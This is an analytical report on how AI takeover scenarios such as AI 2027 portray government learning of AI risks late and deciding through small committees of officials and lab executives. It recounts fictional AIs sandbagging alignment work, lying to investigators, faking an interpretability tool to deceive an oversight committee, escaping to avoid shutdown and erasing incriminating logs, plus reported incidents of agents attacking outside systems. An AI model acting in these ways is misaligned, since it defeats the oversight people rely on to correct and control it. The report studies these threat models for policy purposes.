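# How AI takeover scenarios depict government: late information and small committees of officials and lab executives

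## The two claims about government and how to test them

A fast takeover story is a detailed, dated account of how people could lose control of artificial intelligence within a few years or even months. In the usual plot, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) puts its models to work on AI research. Research speeds up, each model helps to build a stronger one, and eventually the lab is running a misaligned model, one that pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The ending depends on whether anyone notices and stops it. The best-known story of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional lab called OpenBrain month by month to two different endings. It was intended to be predictively accurate, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than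 100 people.

Governments matter in these stories because few others could intervene. Rival labs are months behind, the public has not heard of the newest model, and worried employees can do little except resign or talk to a journalist. The executive branch (the president or prime minister and the departments and agencies under them) can order a lab to stop. OpenBrain's managers keep it informed because it is "basically the only actor that can stop them now", and because it might find out anyway. If officials know early and can act, the story may end differently.

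The stories make two claims about government. The information claim is that the executive branch learns what matters too late, through company briefings or a leak. The decision claim is that a small joint committee of officials and company leaders then makes the decisive choice, rather than only giving advice. In *AI 2027*, this committee is the Oversight Committee, which governs OpenBrain from October 2027.

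Either claim could be true alone, but they are easy to confuse because one leads to the other in the scenarios. A president might learn everything on the same day as the lab and still make the decision with only four advisers and two chief executives. Or officials might learn far too late, from a newspaper, and find that Congress, the courts and allied governments have read it too and want a say. A leak should, if anything, make it harder to keep a decision within a small group. So evidence that officials hear late does not show that a joint committee will decide.

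The claim that government gets information late also needs to specify which information, because a government can know a good deal about what a model can do while knowing nothing about what it is inclined to do. OpenBrain shows officials its strongest model in February 2027, but the evidence that a later model is misaligned comes out only in October, through a leak.

### How a government finds out

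*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users, victims and anyone else with knowledge of an incident as possible sources of reports. Seven channels account for most of the ways government can learn about a technology that a private company builds.

- Voluntary briefing: Anthropic's safety policy of 2025 contained a promise to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).
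- Legal duty to report: California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state.
- The government's own testing: in *AI 2027*, Britain's AI Security Institute has OpenBrain's agreement to share models before deployment.
- Intelligence: in the same story, Chinese spies inside OpenBrain know a model's full abilities when only a few dozen American officials do.
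- Leak or whistleblower: an OpenBrain insider passes an internal memo on misalignment to the *New York Times*.
- Publication: in October 2026 Anthropic published a report on incidents involving its models, without naming the outside systems affected, as Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, recounted.
- An incident that hits a third party: in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by an autonomous agent, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own, in the chronology of Arnold and Llerena.

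These channels differ in who controls the timing. A lab decides when to brief officials and when to publish, while legislators set the deadline for a mandatory report. Officials can test or spy whenever they like, provided they know there is something to look for. Nobody in government controls when a leak or a break-in at another firm happens. The information claim is a prediction that the channels under public control will fail and that officials will depend on the rest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, raised this worry in 2024, when it urged the UK's technology ministry to make sure that government hears of novel AI harms "not through the news" but through incident reporting.

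Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they may not cover incidents that have harmed nobody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the deadlines. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours in most cases. The European definition covers only harm that has already happened, which excludes near misses. California counts loss of control of a model when it causes death or bodily injury, so whether a company must report an event that has hurt nobody may depend on a clause about the model's deceptive evasion. Companies send the Californian report to a state emergency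 office, which may pass it to the federal government but doesn't have to.

A further difficulty is internal deployment, a lab's use of a model inside the company before or without any public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the labs that develop them, and that some may never leave. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explained why this leaves regulators uninformed. When a lab releases a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens when a model stays inside the company, so information gets out only when the company chooses. A regulator can compel disclosure only from a company that it knows the rules cover, but the company holds the facts that would establish coverage,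 such as the computing power used in training. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by posting inspectors on site.

Even where an agreement exists, its wording can create the gap. The British testers in *AI 2027* learn nothing because OpenBrain took "deployment" to mean external deployment. California and New York do better on paper, since both require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But Kwon and Casper note that regulators receive these summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to check them. They also note that neither statute defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers some of the duties. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for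 Responsible Innovation was still proposing that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment gives outsiders no signals at all now looks a little too strong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation at OpenAI, and Hugging Face noticed the attack. But this kind of signal is poor because it comes after the damage, and Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but could not say whose agent it was.

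### Three lags and a deadline

"The government found out late" can describe different failures. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, found "at least three different clocks" in a single episode. This report uses three intervals. The detection lag runs from an event, or the appearance of a new capability, until the company knows about it. The notification lag runs from then until the government is told. The decision lag runs from that point until the government's first binding or effective decision.

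In an invented case, a model at a lab begins on 2 March to hide flaws in the code it writes for its successor. An engineer discovers this on 23 March, so the detection lag is 21 days. The lab tells the government on 27 March, a notification lag of four days. On 26 April the government orders the lab to withdraw the model, a decision lag of 30 days. The lab's reluctance to talk accounts for four of the 55 days of total delay, though critics would probably focus on it.

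In real cases, too, most of the delay can come before the company notices the problem. An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in 2026. Going by the dates in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the company took 72 days to discover this and nine more to tell the police, who complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident. Even a strict reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 72 days, because the company could not report what it had not noticed.

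Two of the dates are harder to fix than the example suggests. Unlike an incident, a capability often has no exact date, because labs retrain internal models and connect them to new tools more or less continuously, and a model may drift from experiment to daily use without a clear moment of deployment. The end of the decision lag can also be unclear. On 9 October 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force was making incident disclosure compulsory, though the task force's statement specified no penalties. Eight days later, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited a recent incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. Whether the lag ended on 9 October depends on whether the labs began to comply.

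Whether these numbers amount to lateness depends on the deadline, meaning the last moment at which action would still work. If, in the invented case, the successor model takes over the lab's security on 1 May and no order to withdraw the old model would help after that, the government's order arrives five days before the deadline. If the deadline were 10 April, the order would come 16 days too late, but a quicker government would have acted in time, because officials had already known for two weeks. If the deadline were 20 March, it would pass before the lab had noticed anything, and only better detection could have helped.

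Information arrives in time if the date of the event, plus the lags for detection, notification and the government's fastest possible decision, falls no later than the deadline. A government that can act in a day can therefore receive the information later than one that needs a month and still meet the deadline.

A delay in notifying the government that would be unremarkable when research is slow could be fatal when it is fast. *AI 2027* measures the pace with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with human researchers alone. In the story the multiplier is 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. A president who hears 30 days late in January has missed the equivalent of three months of ordinary research. By September, the same delay means missing about four years of it. The multiplier covers better algorithms but not the supply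 of computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less, and *AI 2027* predicts diminishing returns eventually.

This is also where the information claim is easiest to misuse. A story's writer invents the deadline and so knows it, but in real life nobody knows it at the time, and people often disagree about it afterwards. If someone waits for things to go badly and then places the deadline just before the government found out, the claim will always be confirmed. A fair test requires specifying which action would have worked, and until when, on grounds other than the outcome.

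### What would count as evidence

The best support for the information claim would be a series of real cases in which a lab knew something important, officials learned of it only when the lab chose to tell them or someone leaked it, and too little time remained to act. Cases in which officials found out through their own tests or intelligence, or received a report in time to act, would count against it. Cases in which a government knows and does nothing are harder to classify, as in *AI 2027*, where the president hears of OpenBrain's model in February, considers his options and puts off major action. If that is the usual pattern, earlier notice would change little, and the stories misidentify the problem.

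The distinctive part of the decision claim is that company leaders are among the deciders and have authority over the result. A small number of deciders is not evidence for the claim, because a few people make nearly every large government decision. The claim would gain support from a case in which executives and officials jointly settled a question that nobody outside the group could easily reopen. Evidence against it would include a president who hears the executives out and then decides without them, a lab that decides alone, a committee whose advice the president is free to ignore, or a legislature that takes the matter over.

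### The choice of cases

This report tests the two claims against eight cases. Two of the cases are groups of narratives: *AI 2027* with its endings, and a set of other scenarios. These narratives define the claims and show whether writers with different assumptions arrive at the same picture of government. They cannot establish that the picture is right, because a writer can simply choose to have the president find out late.

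The third case is a set of exercises in which RAND, an American research institute, simulated White House meetings on an AI crisis. Exercises put people under pressure to choose, so they are useful for testing the decision claim. They are much less useful for testing the information claim, because an exercise begins when its organisers tell the players about the crisis.

Two of the cases are historical technologies: the atomic bomb from 1939 to 1946, and recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another) from 1973 to 1978. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also uses historical comparisons as evidence for policy. The two cases are useful together because governments built the bomb in secret, while biologists debated gene splicing largely in public. Neither technology began inside a private company racing its competitors, which limits what one can infer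 from them about AI labs.

The last three cases are episodes from 2026: White House decisions on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, the incidents in which AI agents went outside their tests, and the accord between the White House and the labs, along with the task force that followed it. The labs and officials in these cases are real, but the episodes are unfinished. Trump gave the task force 120 days from 4 October to submit its recommendations, and the independent committee that is to review compliance with the accord should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

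Eight cases is a small sample, and most of them are American, so they are weak evidence about the Chinese government or the EU. Other states may learn through different channels, or may hardly need channels at all. In *AI 2027*, China nationalises its AI research in 2026, after which the question of when the company tells the state mostly no longer arises.

The public record is also skewed. The news seldom covers a briefing that worked and led to a quiet fix, which makes governments look worse informed than they are. It also seldom covers a capability that a lab has kept secret, which makes them look better informed than they are. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The cases can therefore show that a mechanism exists or that a supposed rule has exceptions, but not how likely it is that the next president will hear too late.

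## The government's part in AI 2027, month by month

In *AI 2027*, news of OpenBrain's models spreads slowly through Washington in May 2027, and the president and his advisers "remain best-informed". They know about Agent-2 and Agent-3, the models that take over most of OpenBrain's research, well before the public does. But they realize late how fast the research is moving, and then the evidence that a model called Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain also reaches them late.

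### From the January silo to the August alarm

The government is OpenBrain's customer before it starts overseeing the company. Late in 2026 the Defense Department hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research through an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that avoids much of the usual procurement procedure. Until October 2027 the White House controls the company largely by adding terms to this contract.

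In *AI 2027*, a closed group called the silo knows by January 2027 what Agent-2 can do. According to a footnote, the group consists of 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 officials. Fifteen of the officials work at the White House, ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five at the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models. Of the OpenBrain members, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten on alignment, the attempt to give models the goals their developers intend. The group knows that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection. The tests behind this finding measured only ability, so nobody knows whether the model would try to do so.

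In February OpenBrain formally presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. The company fears the executive branch's power to stop it, but it also wants favours. A footnote lists less red tape, help with security, federal action to override state laws, and perhaps measures to slow down competitors. A company with these motives will tend to show officials what they want to see. Hacking interests the officials most, because thousands of copies of Agent-2 could search for weaknesses at once. AI climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Advisers from the tech industry talk the president out of nationalising OpenBrain, and he settles for stricter security terms in the defence contract.

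Those terms come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. This time the government responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese lab, but they do little damage.

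By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. They agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about the implications, and they continue to tighten security. The defence contract now requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or their influence because they might become whistleblowers. This makes it less likely that bad news will reach the president and his advisers later. The British government still knows nothing about Agent-3, because its agreement with OpenBrain defines "deployment" narrowly.

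In July the other American labs realise they can't keep up and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the company has the president's support. OpenBrain responds by releasing a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to the public.

Officials become alarmed in August, when AI is speeding up OpenBrain's research about 25-fold. They had found it easy to dismiss an earlier doubling or tripling in speed as the equivalent of hiring good assistants. Now they discuss whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and the president wonders whether the AIs are on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that its systems have passed extensive tests and are fully obedient.

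OpenBrain's researchers could not have justified that answer. In April they saw Agent-3 fabricate data less often as training went on, but they could not tell whether it had become more honest or just better at lying. OpenBrain could have told the president about this uncertainty four months earlier, so it was already keeping something important from him, or at least glossing over it, before Agent-4 existed.

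As part of the White House's preparations, a small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, and the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance finally get useful information and limited access to Agent-3. The government also wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy.

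### The memo and the leak

Agent-4 arrives in September. It helps design its successor, and plans to give that successor goals that serve Agent-4. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to.

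OpenBrain's alignment researchers set out their evidence against Agent-4 in an internal memo and urge the company to stop using it until they understand what is going on. Management hesitates because each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation and DeepCent is only two months behind.

The public first hears about Agent-4 in October, when the memo reaches the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and alignment researchers. Allied governments realise that the models they had seen were already obsolete, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

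*AI 2027* leaves open whether anyone in the White House had read the memo before the newspaper printed it. Fifty officials were in the silo in January, government staff had joined the security team, and the White House was wiretapping employees in August. It would be odd if none of them had heard about the "extremely tense meetings" over whether to shut down the company's best model. If some of them did hear and told nobody senior, part of the failure was inside the government, and a rule requiring OpenBrain to report would not fix that part. The plot depends on officials being close to the company yet unaware of its most important dispute, with no explanation of how that happened.

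### Late, but not too late

The detection, notification and decision lags look quite different for the three main things that officials needed to know.

| What officials needed to know | When the company knows | When the White House knows | First government decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Agent-2 can do | January | January, through officials in the silo; formal briefing in February | February: stricter security terms |
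| That China has stolen Agent-2 | The morning of the theft | Apparently soon afterwards | February: new security staff, cyberattacks on DeepCent |
| That Agent-4 may be misaligned | September | October at the latest | October: the Oversight Committee and its vote |

Of all the news that reaches the government, news of the theft arrives fastest but is the least useful. In the web edition of *AI 2027*, the active part of the operation takes under two hours, so even an immediate call to the White House could not save the model. Officials have some warning of Agent-2's abilities but use that time to consider other questions.

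The evidence about Agent-4 takes the longest to reach the government, but it arrives while officials can still act. The race ending describes December 2027, about two months after the leak, as "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee acts on what it learns in October and humans do keep control. Within the story, then, the outcome depends on the committee's vote rather than on the delay in the evidence.

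The story is weaker evidence than it may seem that October would be early enough, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They also think the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. If everything scaled in proportion, the two months between the leak and the deadline would become ten months or 12 days. A government could hold hearings and perhaps pass a law in ten months, but it could do little more than give an order in 12 days.

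If the White House heard about a problem one month late, it would miss ten months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research at June's progress multiplier of 10, and 50 months' worth at September's multiplier of 50.

Computing power normally accounts for about half of all progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of roughly (*m* + 1)/2. That factor is 5.5 for June, close to the figure of about 5 in *AI 2027*, and 25.5 for September.

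Research this fast also runs out of improvements sooner. If ordinary science would have taken five to ten years to find all the available improvements, research at 50 times the pace would take 37 to 73 days. A month's delay could then cover two-fifths to four-fifths of everything left to discover.

The real figure in 2026 seems to be far lower. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. If its measure is comparable to the story's multiplier, Anthropic would currently make less than two months of ordinary algorithmic progress during a month's delay, and less than one month's progress in the 15 days allowed by a reporting deadline like California's. This is reassuring about the present but a poor test of the forecast, because the story's multiplier rises steeply only later. It is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 2 just before Agent-2 arrives.

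### The Oversight Committee

After the leak, the White House worries that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that the public is angry about jobs. In response, it amends the defence contract again, this time to create the Oversight Committee. Congress passes no law and confirms no members. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up the idea after employees protest. It then tells the public that the company used to be out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

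The joint committee that manages OpenBrain includes several government employees as well as the company's leaders. Its first major decision is whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model they cannot trust. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain does some more safety training and improves monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

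The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two vote differently. Public pressure and the members' own fears produce the vote to slow down, so the leak both informs the government and changes what the committee is willing to do.

*AI 2027* doesn't record how the officials and the executives each voted. The 6–4 result could mean that company leaders outvoted the government or that both groups split, so it's unclear whether giving executives a vote changed the decision.

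A second illustration shows how little protection a committee of ten can add. If the members judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right about Agent-4, the probability that exactly *k* are right is C(10, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten. Adding the probabilities for six to ten members gives about a 63% chance that a majority is right. The chance of a tie is 20%, and the chance that a majority is wrong is 17%. One member deciding alone would be right 60% of the time, so the other nine add only three percentage points.

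Even that small gain depends on the members judging independently, and everything they know about Agent-4 comes from OpenBrain. If they all draw the same conclusion from the same briefing, ten votes are worth no more than one, and the committee is right 60% of the time. If they judge separately but misleading evidence cuts each member's chance of being right to 40%, six or more of them will be right just 17% of the time, so a single member would do better than the committee. If good evidence raises each member's chance to 70%, the committee reaches six correct votes 85% of the time. A government that wants better decisions from such a body should therefore focus more on getting evidence from outside the company than on the number of seats.

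### The race ending: a committee that sees what Agent-5 wants it to see

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November.

Agent-5 can read the company's messages and understands its internal politics better than any human. It works out which evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure it never appears. It also produces evidence to win the committee's trust. For example, it builds a fake tool for inspecting a model's thoughts, which is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. People who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

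At this point more frequent briefings would make things worse, because Agent-5 shapes their content. Even with no notification lag, the committee would still know nothing useful. Its members are informed promptly, but what they are told is false, so the information claim, that officials hear too late, doesn't really describe this failure.

The committee also does not make every decisive choice. China's leader, frightened by his own experts' case that AI is misaligned, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning, and he agrees with them. Nothing in the story suggests that the committee votes on this. Company leaders influence the president directly, as the industry advisers did in February.

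By December, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are talking to Agent-5 directly, many of them for hours a day. Within a few months it knows everything of consequence that happens in the government. In 2028 officials still formally approve high-level decisions, but they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in 2030 the single AI that succeeds them both kills nearly everyone.

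### The slowdown ending: a committee that holds too much power

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that lets copies of the model coordinate, forcing them to communicate in English messages that weaker models can read. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times as much expertise as before. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leaders believe they have enough evidence to shut the model down only after these lies are found. According to a footnote, most people would have needed far less evidence.

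The next problem is that DeepCent is catching up. In November the president negotiates with the leaders of the other American labs. He then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence, to close the leading AI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rival leaders accept this in return for a place in the project.

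The Oversight Committee accordingly expands to five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its main power is over the Spec, the written goals and rules that the models are supposed to follow, which can be changed only with the full committee's approval. The models must also put the committee's formal orders above those of any individual project leader. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, and could plausibly do so by hiding instructions in the Spec that make the AIs secretly loyal to them. To prevent such plots, all members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the models.

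These rules protect the committee's members from one another but do much less for people outside it, as the 2028 election shows. The strongest model, Safer-3, could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members argue over who may use it and finally give both major parties equal access, some on principle and others because they fear a leak if they don't. The vice president is the governing party's candidate, and when voters ask him who controls the AIs, he alludes to a group of experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take control. The vice president answers that Congress would be too slow, which satisfies most of the public, and he wins easily.

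The claim that a small committee makes the decisions applies more fully here than anywhere else in the story. A joint committee controls the rules for the most powerful technology in the world, and outsiders can't easily reopen its decisions. The president still makes some big decisions himself. He consults the committee and his advisers about China, then chooses to try to win outright instead of seeking a compromise.

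The public gets a superintelligent model with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. Later, nearly everyone grows wealthier, but even the richest people rank below the "tiny circle" that controls the AIs. One footnote borrows from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which a generation of "conditioners" gains the power to shape everyone who comes after it. The AIs play this part in the race ending and, according to the footnote, the Oversight Committee plays it in the slowdown ending.

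### Why the story gives government this part

*AI 2027* explains in a footnote why neither Congress nor the courts stop OpenBrain: they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. All three reasons are plausible for a crisis that lasts a few weeks. But the third no longer applies after October, when the public reads about Agent-4 in the newspaper. Congress issues subpoenas, but neither ending mentions them again. In the slowdown ending, Congress passes payments for people who have lost their jobs but otherwise has little effect on events. The other two reasons have to explain why Congress does so little, and *AI 2027* spends little time showing that they would.

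In AI 2027, executives get seats on a joint committee because at each stage the government needs something their companies can withhold. When the White House considers removing OpenBrain's chief executive, employees protest and the White House backs down. The president offers the rival labs' leaders a share of control because a court fight over the transfer of their computing power would be a "political and legal nightmare". A government with its own experts and clear legal powers would therefore have less reason to share control.

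AI 2027 claims little certainty about its details. The writers specified a type of defence contract to be concrete, and say they aren't at all confident in that choice. AI 2027 also calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo, leak or vote, and a duty to report wouldn't help because the company would have nothing to report. The forecast for 2025 and 2026 rests largely on extrapolated trends, while 2027 involves much more guesswork. The writers drew on tabletop exercises and explored many branches besides the two published endings.

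Neither ending is meant as a plan. A note in *AI 2027* presents the slowdown ending as the course most likely to leave humans in control from a bad starting point. *AI 2027* endorses choosing to slow down over racing, but rejects many of the other decisions in both branches. Citing the story as an argument for handing AI to a committee of this kind would therefore be a mistake.

### Disputes about the story's politics

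Critics complain that the story works as an argument for beating China, whatever its writers intended. Much of the drama comes from the race, Chinese models are misaligned in both endings, and only an American model turns out to be safe, so safety and American victory seem to call for the same policy. Defenders reply that racing kills everyone in the race ending, and that humans survive in the other because Americans agree to risk their lead. This is a good answer for the October vote but a weaker one for the months that follow, when the United States gathers five times DeepCent's computing power and the president turns down a compromise. A reader could reasonably conclude that slowing down is fine for a country that has a large enough lead.

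Critics also complain that the scenario resembles a pitch to investors in OpenAI, where Kokotajlo used to work. OpenBrain is far ahead of everyone, the president protects it from regulation, and then the government closes its competitors and sells it their computers. These critics accuse him of having absorbed the company's assumptions, not of promoting it. His defenders answer that he held similar views before he joined, left over safety concerns, and put a large amount of equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His biography seems inconclusive either way. The assumption of a single dominant lab matters more, because it makes a single committee much more likely. With three or four labs at the same level, officials would hear competing accounts of the danger, and control of one company would matter much less.

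Some critics also find the proposed remedy absurdly weak, since human survival seems to require only that officials listen a little more to a safety team. Kokotajlo has replied that the story depicts an incompetent government influenced by corporate lobbyists, and that he and his colleagues were working on a branch with a competent one. On that reading, the Oversight Committee is a forecast of how an incompetent government would make decisions, which leaves open what a competent one would do.

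The sharpest disagreement is over the committee's power. Critics argue that if a few executives and officials might take over the world or decide an election, that possibility should be the story's main subject rather than a subplot. Defenders point to the appendices on power grabs and on who rules the future. The critics have a point about emphasis. In the slowdown ending, most of the committee's story comes after the vote, though many people remember the vote as the moment when humanity is saved or lost.

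Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some critics took this as proof that reading the scenario had led him to worry about China instead of AI. Others were encouraged that he hadn't dismissed a pause, and noted that Washington had thought in terms of competition with China long before the scenario appeared.

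The interview also shows the limits of early warning. Vance had read a general account of the danger two years before the fictional crisis, but he could not have learned from any published scenario whether a particular model was misaligned. His reason for doubting that America could pause is also the one OpenBrain's executives give the Oversight Committee after it hears the evidence about Agent-4.

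## How other scenarios depict official knowledge and decision

Officials in *AI 2027* get nearly all their knowledge of the best models from one company, OpenBrain, because it is far ahead of everyone else. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. In this scenario, Agent-4 escapes when it expects OpenBrain to shut it down, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it more or less submits.

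### Three labs instead of one

Officials get an earlier warning because the race is closer. All three labs need revenue and investors, so they sell powerful agents to the public sooner. In the early summer of 2027, a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers then discover that the model had identified the overdose risk and told nobody. The White House assigns more federal staff to all three labs. Congress passes a law requiring the labs to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for national security tests.

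When a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 on 10 October, officials can therefore do more than question OpenBrain. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The Energy Department runs isolated copies of both and gives each the other's complete logs and memories. Over a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken humans months to design. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's record. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, on the grounds that it is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

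Rival labs help the government here in two ways. The race to market puts a dangerous model in the hands of customers, who notice the deaths it causes. A second lab also has a model good enough to examine OpenBrain's, so officials don't have to rely on OpenBrain's own account of it. China's leaders lack an independent check because their researchers interpret the American test results using DeepCent's model, Deep-1, which is secretly cooperating with Agent-4.

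The decision is also easier because the president can switch to a rival model, Elara-3. A president with only one leading model has to choose between using it and falling behind China. Having an alternative may therefore contribute as much to the shutdown order as the evidence does.

The improvement also depends on the scenario's assumptions of a somewhat more competent government and slightly easier alignment, not only on the extra labs. Its lead author admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He expects competition to increase the risk of catastrophe by discouraging labs from spending on safety, but gives this effect little weight because OpenBrain uses just 3% of its computing power for alignment in either story. One reader doubted that four deaths would change anything, and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000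 people by accident before the government acted. Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the treaty that follows a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said such things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises.

The president makes the most important choice of the autumn himself. An Oversight Committee like the one in *AI 2027* appears only in November, after the shutdown, and close allies later get votes on some of its biggest decisions. In December the AIs negotiate a deal among themselves. Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, is to get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the deal to the White House, which accepts it and keeps it secret from everyone below the top of the government. The group involved is small, but nothing suggests that executives vote on the deal, and the group mostly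 ratifies the AIs' terms.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to take charge of AI development much earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that some kind of government project to build human-level AI would be running by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to start dramatically speeding up its own development in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, to exist by 2030. In his scenario the government is "incredibly late and hamfisted", but it is in charge before the most dangerous period starts.

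This lateness has little to do with secrecy. Aschenbrenner compares it to the spring of 2020, when he thought the coming epidemic was obvious and almost nobody took it seriously. Within weeks the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The evidence had been public, so most of that delay was decision lag, and faster notification would not have shortened it much. For AI, he expects officials to take the technology seriously as they see software engineers losing jobs to AI agents, or a frightening demonstration such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might also persuade them.

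Aschenbrenner would give executives little say. He considers it reckless to leave a decisive military technology under the command of a chief executive or a nonprofit board, and wants a chain of command that ends with the government. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies, and might deal with the Defense Department as Boeing does. His model is the Manhattan Project, but he wants Congress involved and suggests Senate confirmation for the main officials. The labs' role would be closer to that of a contractor working for a customer than to that of a member of a joint committee. But he leaves the details open and complains that hardly anyone has thought about them, so a joint venture could easily end up with a board on which both the government and the companies vote.

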